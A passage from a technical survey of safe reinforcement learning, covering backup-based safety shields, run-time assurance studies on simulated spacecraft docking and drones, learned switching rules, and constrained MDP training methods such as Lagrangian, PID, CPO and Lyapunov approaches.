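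As on the cart-pole, the backup is an LQR and a sum-of-squares search verifies the final set, but here the search accounts for disturbances. The controller must be gentle enough that the thrusters never saturate within the set, yet forceful enough to resist disturbances, so the verified set is small. The published values of P and the threshold on V imply that a spacecraft at rest is in the set only if it points within about 77° to 86° of the target direction, depending on the axis. The safety limit is 175°, so a one-step test against this set would rule out roughly half the permitted range.

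Abate and colleagues tested the filter on a platform that floats on air bearings and carries a laser pointer. In place of a learned policy, a person with a joystick tried to point the laser into a ring that the filter had to keep it out of. The filter predicted the motion for 0.6 seconds under the joystick command and a further 15 seconds under the backup. Computing the 156 boxes took about one millisecond, and the controller updated every 100 milliseconds. When the filter intervened after 22.5 seconds, the boxes showed that the backup would return the platform to the verified set within 11 seconds. The platform stayed within its limit throughout the run of about a minute. The guarantee comes from the bounds and holds only if the disturbance stays below the assumed 0.02 N m on each axis.

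If the disturbances are random and have no useful bound, the designer has to accept a probabilistic guarantee. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends MPS to this case. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) summarises the extended method's guarantee as a probability of recovery estimated by random sampling. The 2025 paper also notes that all these methods require an explicit description of the safe states.

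### When the backup ignores the task

A longer simulation does not change the state the backup steers toward. This hardly matters on the pendulum, because the LQR steers toward the state the task requires. But a mobile robot's backup may only brake, and if the robot stops in front of an obstacle whenever its policy steers too close, it may never reach its goal.

Part of the problem is the test MPS uses. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that MPS allows an action only if the backup could safely take over at the next update, even if the policy would remain safe by continuing. Suppose a policy steers a car around an obstacle and the backup brakes in a straight line. MPS would intervene midway through the swerve, even though braking then would cause a collision and finishing the swerve would not. A related filter called gatekeeper also considers later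 switching times and picks the latest one from which the backup can recover. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where MPS does, and possibly in more. But the backup may be unable to recover before the chosen switching time, so until then safety depends on the policy doing what the simulation predicted.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the MPS test and change the response when an action fails it. Their method, DMPS, searches for a sequence of actions that maximises

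R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and Q is the policy's own estimate of the total reward still to come. The original backup must be able to recover from every planned state. The robot executes only the first action and then repeats the test. If the search finds no plan, the original backup acts, so the safety proof is unaffected.

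Banerjee and colleagues use recovery regret to measure the harm a backup does. Recovery regret is the expected difference between the best achievable return and the return after one backup action, over the states where the shield intervenes. They prove that this difference is at most 2Bγⁿ + δ for a planned action. Here B is the largest error in Q at the end of the plan, and δ is the amount by which the search falls short of the best plan. As the search continues, δ shrinks to zero. The factor of 2 arises because Q may overestimate the value of the chosen plan and underestimate that of the best one.

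This bound tightens slowly as the horizon grows. Banerjee and colleagues use a horizon of five steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the value in Bastani's experiment, γ⁵ is still 0.95. Halving the bound would take 69 steps, so at short horizons DMPS relies mainly on a good estimate of Q. The proof also holds only if the planner is allowed to choose the best path, so it doesn't cover the swerving car, whose best path includes states from which the backup can't recover.

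The experimental evidence is stronger. Banerjee and colleagues compared DMPS with MPS on 13 simulated tasks, using five random seeds for each. On the eight tasks with moving obstacles, DMPS triggered its shield an average of 21.3 times per episode, against 90.4 for MPS. These averages come from the paper's results for each task and match its claimed 76 per cent reduction, although the averages stated in its text are 24.7 and 124.1.

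DMPS had its largest advantage when the robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. When the policy controlled acceleration directly, MPS triggered its shield 239.8 times per episode and earned a return of −0.9, while DMPS triggered it 24.2 times and earned 13.0. The MPS backup kept pushing the robot away from the first wall, so the policy gained little experience beyond it. With a single wall and the same controls, both methods earned 11.6. MPS did slightly better than DMPS on a car that has to climb a hill.

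DMPS also records both the policy's rejected action, with a large penalty, and the action that replaced it. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the rejected action. The replacement training that failed for Phan and colleagues lacked this penalty information. Each planned step in DMPS took 0.4 seconds on average in unoptimised Python, eight times the pendulum's update interval. Banerjee and colleagues also assume a perfect deterministic model.

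Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to small grids. Dyna-Q learns a table of Q values from real steps and from practice on a model of the environment. Their shield checks whether the policy would break a safety rule within the next N steps. If so, it copies the Q values for nearby cells, practises on the model with unsafe moves replaced, and chooses the next move from the updated copy. Safety is easy to prove because the shield checks every move before the agent makes it. Jin and colleagues argue that the moves also become optimal if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable cell, the obstacles do not move, and the learning settings are suitable.

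Jin and colleagues trained an agent on one grid and tested it on an altered one. When new obstacles blocked the trained route, a shield that replaced unsafe moves with a stop left the agent stuck for ever. The predictive shield also got stuck with N = 0, but it reached the goal in 6 per cent more steps than the optimum with N = 1 and 5 per cent more with N = 2. In a second grid, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The simple stopping shield was optimal here, because the agent waited at the gate and went through as soon as it opened, while the predictive shield took 5 to 6 per cent more steps. Jin and colleagues note that this result depends on when the gate opens.

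Moving obstacles are harder. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, more than half of even the larger test grid. A shield that guarantees safety has to keep the agent out of all of them, so a longer lookahead can leave the agent with fewer permitted moves.

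## Aerospace studies: training under the override and learning when to switch

Neural Simplex and DMPS both penalise the actions they reject, so the policy can learn to avoid them. If a training set-up leaves out the penalty, or records the backup's action instead of the policy's, the policy may learn to rely on the backup. Researchers at Vanderbilt University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory trained 880 agents to study this, mainly on simulated spacecraft docking.

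### The docking task

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) describe the task in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. A 12 kg spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 m from a target spacecraft. It docks if it comes within 20 m of the target at less than 0.2 m/s, and crashes if it arrives faster. The policy sets the thrust on each axis once per second, and a second of full thrust on one axis changes the velocity by 0.083 m/s. For the choice of constraints, they refer to earlier work, including *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safe Satellite Docking* by Dunlap, Mote, Delsing and Hobbs.

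The plant model is the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation of how one spacecraft moves relative to another in orbit. At these distances and speeds, orbital effects amount to less than 2 per cent of full thrust. The plant therefore tolerates errors much better than the pendulum does; for example, a spacecraft moving at 0.5 m/s can stop in about six seconds.

The main safety constraint is a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches:

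v ≤ 0.2 + 2nd

Here v is the speed in metres per second, d is the distance in metres, and n = 0.001027 rad/s is the rate at which the target circles the Earth. The limit is 0.51 m/s at 150 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m. Docking requires a speed of less than 0.2 m/s. An RTA layer that enforces the limit therefore does not guarantee a safe docking, because a spacecraft can obey the limit throughout its approach and still crash.

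### Four kinds of override

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) divided RTA designs into four kinds and built one of each for three-dimensional docking to compare their computation times. The four kinds come from combining two choices. An explicit design has a formula for the safe states, like the pendulum's ellipse, while an implicit design simulates the backup, as MPS does. A simplex design replaces an unsafe action with the backup's action, while an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) searches for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed.

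An ASIF uses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states, and it prevents h from falling when h is zero. For the speed limit, h = 0.2 + 2nd − v. Suppose the spacecraft is 100 m out and heading straight for the target at the limit, 0.405 m/s. As it approaches, the limit drops by 2nv, or about 0.0008 m/s, every second, so the spacecraft must slow down at least that fast. If we ignore orbital effects, this takes 1 per cent of full thrust. When the policy outputs full forward thrust, the ASIF replaces it with this gentle braking, whereas a simplex backup may brake much harder.

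### What enters the training data

The agent earns 0.0125 points for each metre it gets closer, so this step is worth 0.005 points. The simplest set-up records the step as "full thrust, reward 0.005", although the filter actually braked. In the data, full thrust at the speed limit appears to be safe and to earn reward, and the learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to choose it. The agent never gets data on what full thrust would have done without the filter.

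Hamilton and colleagues compared five set-ups for docking:

- no override and no safety penalty;
- no override, with a penalty for breaking the speed limit;
- an override, with the agent's own action recorded and no penalty;
- the same, with a penalty for each intervention;
- an override, with the executed action recorded in place of the agent's own.

They used two learning algorithms: PPO, which learns only from steps taken with its current policy, and SAC, which also reuses older steps. For each combination, they trained ten agents from different random seeds, then tested every agent 100 times with the override and 100 times without it. Hamilton's (2022) dissertation also covers run-time assurance and the main families of safe reinforcement learning.

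### Agents without their override

These are the results for PPO on two-dimensional docking with an implicit simplex override:

| Training set-up | Docked with override | Docked without override | Steps over the limit per run, without override |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No override, speeding penalised | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Override, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
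| Override, interventions penalised | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Override, executed action recorded | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs the override to be safe and successful, and they look for a sharp drop in results when the override is off. The agents in the third row fit this description, but those in the first row, which never trained with an override, show a similar drop. An override makes an unsafe policy look better whether or not the policy trained with it. Neither group was penalized for breaking the speed limit, and both broke it on about 145 steps per run. The missing penalty therefore explains more of the drop than training with the override does.

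The docking percentages are also noisy. Hamilton and colleagues retrained the agents without an override for each of the four kinds of RTA, in effect running the same experiment four times. When tested without an override, the unpenalised agents docked in 20 to 47 per cent of runs and the penalised ones in 68 to 93 per cent, so differences of 20 points in the table could easily be due to chance. The speeding counts are much steadier, at 126 to 144 steps without the penalty and about one with it.

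Dependence on the filter is clearest in the unpenalised agents that trained under an explicit ASIF. With the filter on, runs averaged 327 steps, and the filter changed the action on 288 of them. Under the speed limit, an approach from 125 m takes at least about 310 seconds, so these agents were travelling close to the limit nearly all the way while the filter controlled their speed. Without the filter, runs averaged 137 steps, and only 23 per cent ended in docking.

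Penalising interventions worked for one kind of override in two-dimensional docking and failed for the other three:

| Override during training, interventions penalised | Docked with override | Docked without override | Steps over the limit per run, without override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Implicit simplex | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit ASIF | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Implicit ASIF | 95% | 77% | 156 |

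The size of the penalties probably explains why the implicit simplex failed here. Agents lost 0.001 points per intervention, a fifth of what they earn in one step by closing at the speed limit from 100 m, but at least 0.1 for exceeding the limit. They therefore had a strong reason not to speed but little reason to avoid interventions. With the three overrides that failed, penalised agents triggered between 108 and 205 interventions per run and still scored about 2 points, so they can hardly have exceeded the limit while the override was on. Hamilton and colleagues credit the simplex designs with leaving the agent more room to explore, because they intervene only at the last moment, but this does not explain the implicit simplex's failure.

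The explicit simplex trained the most independent agents, but it seems to have let the spacecraft go slightly over the limit before braking. Unpenalised agents scored −22.5 on average with this override on, and no other item in the reward could have lowered their score that much. A penalised agent that relied on the override would have lost at least 0.1 points per step, which was enough to teach it to slow down. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

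PPO gave its worst results when the executed action was recorded. In every docking experiment, these agents docked in at most 3 per cent of runs with the override and never without it. The study's pendulum had the same equations as the one used here, but a 15 N m motor and an angle limit of 1 rad. Without the override, the PPO agents trained on executed actions lasted an average of 65 steps out of 200, while all the other PPO agents lasted the full 200. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the override kept the agents from exploring. PPO's update also assumes that the policy chose each recorded action, which is false whenever the backup acted. SAC does not need this assumption, and its agents balanced the pendulum equally well when trained on executed actions.

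One SAC result shows how an average can hide a failure. Agents trained under the override with no penalty, then tested without the override, lasted 199.8 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Over 1,000 test runs, these figures imply that one run failed, after seven steps. The average return was almost the same as for agents trained without an override, none of which failed.

SAC rarely learned to dock, succeeding in at most 11 per cent of runs under any set-up. The environments' developers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that PPO benefits more than SAC from an override during training, but the docking results are weak evidence for this, because SAC mostly failed with or without one.

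An override can also prevent an agent from completing its task. In three-dimensional docking, the implicit ASIF intervened on every step. Agents trained with a speeding penalty but no override docked in 80 per cent of runs without this filter and 3 per cent with it. Three groups of agents trained under the filter achieved identical average scores when tested with it, presumably because the filter determined every action.

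Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without an override and penalising violations. Where training itself has to be safe, they recommend keeping the override and penalising its interventions. The first option is practical in simulation, where a crash does no damage.

### Learning when to switch

In the designs so far, an engineer writes the switching rule. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) learn the rule instead. At each step, their switch runs either the untrusted controller or the safe one. They want the rule that earns the most reward without ever entering an unsafe state. The reward can, for example, favor running the untrusted controller as often as possible.

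If the system switches to the backup controller only when a simulation of the untrusted controller predicts a violation, it may switch too late. Switching at the edge of the recoverable region is safe but also prevents some harmless actions, such as those of the swerving car.

Miller and colleagues prove that a suitable change to the reward turns the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A simple version for a deterministic model with N states shows why this can work. Give one point for each step of the untrusted controller and none for the safe one, with a discount factor γ. If the plant enters an unsafe state, end the run and subtract a penalty P. Suppose the switching rule depends only on the current state. A run that has not reached an unsafe state after N steps must have visited some state twice, so it is in a loop and will never reach one. A run that does reach one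 earns less than 1/(1 − γ) and loses at least γᴺP. If

P ≥ 1/((1 − γ)γᴺ)

then every unsafe rule has a negative total and every safe rule has a total of zero or more. The best rule is therefore safe whenever a safe rule exists.

With γ = 0.99 and only 1,000 states, this requires a penalty of about 2.3 million points, and a model of an aircraft has far more states. Rewards on such different scales are hard to learn from, so the algorithm may not find the best rule. Any rule with a non-negative total is safe, even if it isn't the best, and one simulated run is enough to compute the total. This check covers only one starting state and assumes the model is exact.

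Miller and colleagues simulated aircraft in one, two and three dimensions, including scenarios in which one vehicle follows another past obstacles. They compared the learned switch with a reachability-based switch, which computes the states the plant could reach and switches if any of them is unsafe. In most scenarios, the learned switch let the untrusted controller run for significantly more of the time.

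Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, consider a backup that can be used only once. It cuts the thrust of a hexarotor, a drone with six rotors, and opens a parachute, which ends the flight. The drone has to stay inside a permitted region called the envelope. The switch loses 1 point if the drone leaves the envelope and α points if the parachute opens.

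A larger α makes the switch accept more risk. Suppose it has one last chance to open the parachute, and the parachute always works. With α = 0.1, the better choice is to keep flying as long as the chance of leaving the envelope is below 10 per cent. The rule weighs the expected penalty for opening the parachute against the expected penalty for leaving the envelope, so it does not guarantee that the drone stays inside.

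Lazarus and colleagues wanted a switch that people could check, so they avoided neural networks. The switch scores each of its two actions with a weighted sum of a few features and picks the action with the higher score. The features describe the drone's velocity, the direction and distance to the nearest edge of the permitted region, the wind, and whether the parachute is already open.

Flying east is dangerous near the eastern edge and safe near the western one, and the reverse is true for flying west. No weighted sum of the velocity and the direction to the edge can rank both dangerous cases above both safe ones, so the designer has to supply a feature that combines velocity and direction, such as the speed towards the nearest edge.

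The parachute also makes exploration difficult. A standard method picks a random action on a small share of steps. If this share is 1 per cent and half of the random actions open the parachute, fewer than 1 per cent of 1,000-step flights finish without opening it, so training includes almost no completed missions. Lazarus and colleagues therefore had to make random openings much rarer. They report that the learned switch consistently outperformed a hand-designed one in their experiments.

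Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the switching rule fixed and learn an extra backup. Each hand-designed backup keeps the plant inside a small verified set, and the extra one, a neural network, learns to bring the plant back to these sets from further away. A state counts as recoverable if any backup passes the MPS simulation test from there. A poorly trained network therefore adds few recoverable states but removes none, and the region open to exploration grows as the network improves.

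The simulation checks safety only at sample times, so Rabiee and Safari add a margin for the motion in between. If the samples are T seconds apart, the state is never more than T/2 seconds from one of them. The margin is the product of T/2, the plant's top speed through its state space, and the fastest rate at which the safety function can change with the state. In their inverted pendulum example, the learned backup let the policy explore a larger region with no violations during training.

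### Flight and hardware tests

Of the real machines described so far, only the four-legged robots of Cao, Mao and their colleagues combined a learned controller with a backup. People controlled the F-16 and the air-bearing platform.

In the closest test for spacecraft tasks, *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024; AIAA SciTech 2025) ran a neural network controller and an RTA filter on real quadrotors that imitated the motion of spacecraft inspecting another spacecraft. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) studied a harder version in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, in which the agent controls both position and orientation. They trained the agent with and without RTA, and ran the policy and the RTA at different rates.

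The quadrotor experiment tested the policy and the filter with real sensors, motors and delays, but not with a spacecraft's thrusters or in orbit. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) separately examines how long learned policies and RTA take to run on processors made for space.

Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes an aircraft taxiing demonstration in which several different monitors checked a neural network. The system stayed safe when the network had defects. The network was not a reinforcement learning policy.

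## Constrained Markov decision processes: a limit on expected cost

The penalty for interventions in Hamilton and colleagues' docking study was probably too small. A designer who penalises violations has to guess the size of the penalty, and a guess that works for one task can fail on the next. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the designer set a limit on violations instead. The training algorithm then searches for a penalty that keeps violations within that limit on average over runs.

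### Reward, cost and a limit

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost C, which the algorithm counts separately from the reward R, and a limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit the standard formulation to a 1999 book by Altman. The problem is to find the policy π that maximises

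J(π) = E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

subject to

J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ d

where E is the average over runs, γ is the discount factor, and the sums cover all steps of a run. On the pendulum, C could be 1 for each step that ends more than 0.15 rad from upright and 0 for every other step. J_C is then the average number of unsafe steps per run, with later steps counting for less.

Linear programming finds the best policy exactly if there are finitely many states and actions and the designer knows the transition probabilities. Robots have continuous states and their designers rarely know the probabilities, so most research is on approximate methods.

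A cumulative limit suits damage that builds up. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives the example of wear on a robot's components, where no single step breaks the rule. Kushwaha and Biron report that constraints are commonly divided into cumulative ones and instantaneous ones, which apply at every step. The pendulum's angle limit is instantaneous. A designer can turn it into a cumulative cost by counting unsafe steps, but this loses some information.

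### Two policies with the same expected cost

Each run lasts 200 steps, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step and no discounting. The grazing policy is unsafe on 1 per cent of the steps in every run. The crashing policy is unsafe on every step in 1 per cent of runs and safe in the rest.

| | Grazing policy | Crashing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe steps per run | 2 | 2 |
| Runs with a violation | 100% | 1% |
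| Most unsafe steps in one run | 2 | 200 |

Both policies satisfy the constraint of a CMDP with d = 2, and if they earn the same return, they are equally good solutions to it. Which one is worse in practice depends on the machine. The pendulum's angle limit leaves a margin, so grazing it does no harm, whereas in a crash the rod falls. If the limit instead marks the position of someone's hand, the grazing policy hits the hand in every run. An RTA layer prevents both grazing and crashing if its assumptions hold.

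Discounting doesn't distinguish the two policies either. With γ = 0.99, both have an expected cost of 0.87 if the grazing policy's unsafe steps occur at random times. Discounting does give later violations less weight, so one on the last step adds only 0.135 to the cost.

The tie follows from the form of the objective. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, rewrite both sums using the occupation measure

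ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗP(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. Expected return and expected cost depend on the policy only through ρ. Because ρ averages over runs, it contains no record of which unsafe steps happened in the same run.

### From an average to a probability

A limit on the average does restrict how often bad runs can happen. Suppose the total cost of a run is never negative and averages at most d. Runs that cost at least a contribute at least a times their probability to this average, so

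P(total cost ≥ a) ≤ d/a

This is Markov's inequality. For d = 2 and a = 200 the bound is 1 per cent, which is exactly the crashing policy's failure rate, so no policy with expected cost at most 2 can fail completely more often. For a = 1 the bound is 2, which does not restrict a probability, and the grazing policy violates the limit in every run.

A designer who wants violations in at most 1 per cent of runs can set the cost limit d to 0.01. This is much stricter than necessary when failures are long, because a policy whose failures last all 200 steps of a run may then fail in only one run in 20,000. It is better to assign a cost of 1 to only the first violation in each run, so that the expected cost equals the probability of a violation. With discounting, the bound on the probability of a violation by step t weakens to d/γᵗ, or about 7.4d by the end of a 200-step run at γ = 0.99.

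If d = 0, Markov's inequality gives P(total cost ≥ 1) ≤ 0, so a policy that meets the limit exactly has zero probability of a violation. With discounting, the same argument applies to each step separately and leads to the same conclusion. The guarantee holds almost surely over the starting states and random events in the model. In practice, it is nearly as strong as the pointwise guarantee of an RTA layer.

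The CMDP framework can therefore express strict safety. Its guarantees weaken when the designer chooses a positive limit, when training meets the limit only approximately, and while the policy is still learning. Testing can't prove that the violation rate is zero. After 1,000 runs without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The eigenvalue test for the pendulum's backup, by contrast, covers infinitely many states.

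### Lagrangian training

The most common way to train a policy for a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. For a weight λ ≥ 0, called the Lagrange multiplier, the policy maximises

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. After each batch of runs, the algorithm estimates the expected cost and updates the price:

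λ ← max(0, λ + k(J_C − d))

where k is a step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy has cost to spare. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the rest, because for a fixed λ the problem has a single reward, R − λC.

Achiam and colleagues show why one might learn the penalty weight instead of fixing it. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle wider than its permitted area. With a fixed weight of 1, the robot ran outside the area and incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

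However, the learned weight tends to oscillate. A small model shows how. Let x be the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. The pursuit of reward pushes x up at speed 1, and the penalty pushes it down at speed λ:

dx/dt = 1 − λ, dλ/dt = αx

Suppose training starts exactly at the limit with λ = 0. The cost rises, and so does λ. The cost peaks when λ reaches 1, but it is still above the limit, so λ keeps growing. By the time the cost is back at the limit, λ has reached 2, and the cost goes on to fall as far below the limit as it had risen above it. The two equations combine into d²x/dt² = −αx, the equation for a mass on a spring without friction.

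Control engineers would recognise this as integral control, where the correction depends on the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues make this connection and add two more terms from a standard industrial controller, the PID controller:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The K_P term responds to the current excess. In the small model it adds friction to the spring, so the oscillation dies out. The K_D term responds to rising cost, even below the limit, and can prevent an overshoot. It is zero when the cost falls, so it never discourages the policy from becoming safer.

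Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. The standard method oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. A larger K_I made the oscillations faster and smaller, as the spring model predicts, but it also reduced the return, because noise in the cost estimates made the weight swing between extremes. Adding the K_P term damped the oscillations and kept returns high over a wide range of settings. In the four environments where they measured total violations over training, the K_P term reduced the total for all but the largest values of K_I.

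These results concern how closely the average cost follows its limit. In the oscillation tests, the limit was between 50 and 200 per episode of 1,000 steps, so even a perfectly controlled policy could incur some cost from hazards without exceeding it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions further controllers for the weight, from 2026, that are designed to respond faster.

### When the right weight exists

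Lagrangian training relies on the assumption that some weight λ leads to the best policy within the limit. For each λ, the maximum of L over all policies is at least the best return that the limit allows. The lowest of these maxima is the dual value, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the best permitted return. In many optimisation problems the gap is positive, so no weight reproduces the constrained answer. Paternain and colleagues prove a version of the assumption by showing that the gap is zero for a CMDP if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

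The proof relies on occupation measures. Any weighted average of two policies' measures, ρ₁ and ρ₂, is itself the measure of some policy. Return and cost are linear in ρ, so this policy's return and cost are the same weighted averages of the original two. Allowing a little more cost therefore never causes the kind of sudden jump in return that opens a duality gap. Such an average can be obtained by choosing one of the two policies at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. The crashing policy does this, following a disastrous policy in 1 per cent of runs and a safe one in the rest. The theorem depends on the same averaging that makes the grazing and crashing policies tie.

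Even with the right weight, training may not find a policy that meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 2 and the only options are a risky policy with return 10 and cost 4, a safe policy with return 6 and cost 0, and mixtures of the two. The best permitted choice follows each policy in half of the runs, for a return of 8. The right weight is λ = 1, where L equals 8 for both policies, so the gap is zero. Below 1 the risky policy scores higher, and above 1 the safe policy does. A training algorithm that always picks the higher-scoring policy therefore switches between a cost of 4 and a cost of 0 as λ moves around 1. Its average cost over training can be 2 even though half of its policies exceed the limit.

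*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws the conclusion that constrained reinforcement learning seems no harder in principle than the ordinary kind, apart from finding the right weights. The difficulty is that each weight requires the solution of a full reinforcement learning problem, which neural networks solve only approximately. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss from using a network is at most

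(B₀ + λB)ε/(1 − γ)

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost in a single step, λ is the right weight for a slightly stricter limit, and ε measures how closely the network can imitate any policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is no more than one step's largest reward plus λ times one step's largest cost. They acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of the action, so ε need not be small.

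The theorem also doesn't cover the strictest limit, zero, because no policy can have a cost strictly below it and Slater's condition therefore fails. J_C − d is then never negative, so the update rule can never reduce the weight. Suppose a one-step problem has an action a between 0 and 1 that earns a reward of a and causes a violation with probability a². The only safe action is a = 0, but for any weight λ above ½, the best action in the penalised problem is 1/(2λ). A weight of 100 still leads to a violation once in 40,000 runs, and no finite weight brings the rate to zero. Some finite weight is enough if the numbers of states and actions are finite, but that result doesn't cover continuous actions such as torques.

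Uncertainty about the plant can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. The gap is positive in general and disappears when the interval contains a single value. It arises because the worst case can differ from one policy to another, so worst-case cost is no longer linear in a single occupation measure.

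### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep the policy near its limit throughout training. Lagrangian training carries the weight over from one update to the next, so the weight may lag behind changes in the policy. CPO instead calculates a new weight at every update.

Data from the current policy π say little about policies that behave very differently. CPO therefore searches only within a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities stay close to those of π. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and allows an average divergence of at most δ. Within this region, it maximises the predicted gain in return, subject to

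J_C(π) + predicted change in cost ≤ d

The prediction assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. Achiam and colleagues bound the error from this assumption. After the update, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses the next action and the old policy chooses the rest, compared with the old policy choosing them all.

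With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information once ε exceeds 0.07. ε is determined by the worst state, and for a pendulum at the edge of its recoverable region, one wrong push can turn a future without violations into a fall, so ε can be large. The bound shows that smaller updates are safer, but it is too loose to certify a controller like this one. It also limits only the expected cost, so it allows the crashing policy.

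A stricter version of the update keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is. Achiam and colleagues rejected it for practical use because its steps would be too small. CPO instead uses estimates from sampled runs and simplified formulas for the cost and the trust region, so it can exceed the limit. When no policy in the trust region seems to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward for one update and only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost.

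"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with Lagrangian training on simulated point masses, four-legged robots and a humanoid. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every task. Lagrangian training usually ended within the limit but often strayed from it earlier in training. On the circle task, the four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Its cost then rose sharply before the weight on the cost could adapt. Starting that weight at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

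This advantage did not carry over to Safety Gym. Stooke and colleagues note that an earlier comparison there found that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. CPO's theoretical bound is therefore not a reliable guide to which method works best in practice.

### A Lyapunov function for a budget

A third approach borrows a term from control theory. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with a baseline policy that already meets the limit. They look for a function L of the state that is zero when the run ends, at most d in the starting state, and satisfies

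C(s) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(s)

in every other state when the baseline acts. Any other policy that satisfies this inequality is also within the limit. On average, L falls at each step by at least the cost of that step. It starts at no more than d and ends at zero, so the expected total cost is at most d. The inequality turns a limit on whole runs into a separate condition for each state.

L works like a budget. Suppose the baseline takes 40 steps on average to reach its goal and hits one obstacle on the way. A limit of five obstacles leaves four unused, or 0.1 per step. L can be the number of obstacles that the baseline still expects to hit, plus 0.1 for each remaining step. In a state from which the baseline would take 20 more steps and hit nothing, L is 2. Suppose a shortcut from that state leads onto an obstacle from which nine steps remain, where L is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The policy may take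 the shortcut because 1.9 is less than 2.

The pendulum's V is the same kind of budget for the LQR cost, which is positive everywhere except at the target, so V keeps falling until the pendulum gets there. The obstacle cost, however, is zero in every safe state, so L can stay constant while an agent walks in circles. Chow and colleagues' L therefore bounds expected cost but does not prove stability.

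Chow and colleagues' method starts with a policy that meets the limit, computes a better one that also meets it, and uses that as the next baseline. With exact calculations, every policy in the sequence stays within the limit and none performs worse than the one before. The proof that the method can find the best policy assumes a baseline that is already close to the best, which they admit is hard to check.

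The experiments used a 25 × 25 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while limiting the number of obstacles it crossed. One move in 20 went in a random direction. When the transition probabilities were given, the method stayed within the limit and earned good returns at every density of obstacles. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal on most grids but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. In the learning experiments, neural networks estimated L and training started from a random policy, which might not meet the limit. Once the method found a safe policy, later policies were also safe, but the proof does not guarantee this because it does not cover errors in the networks.

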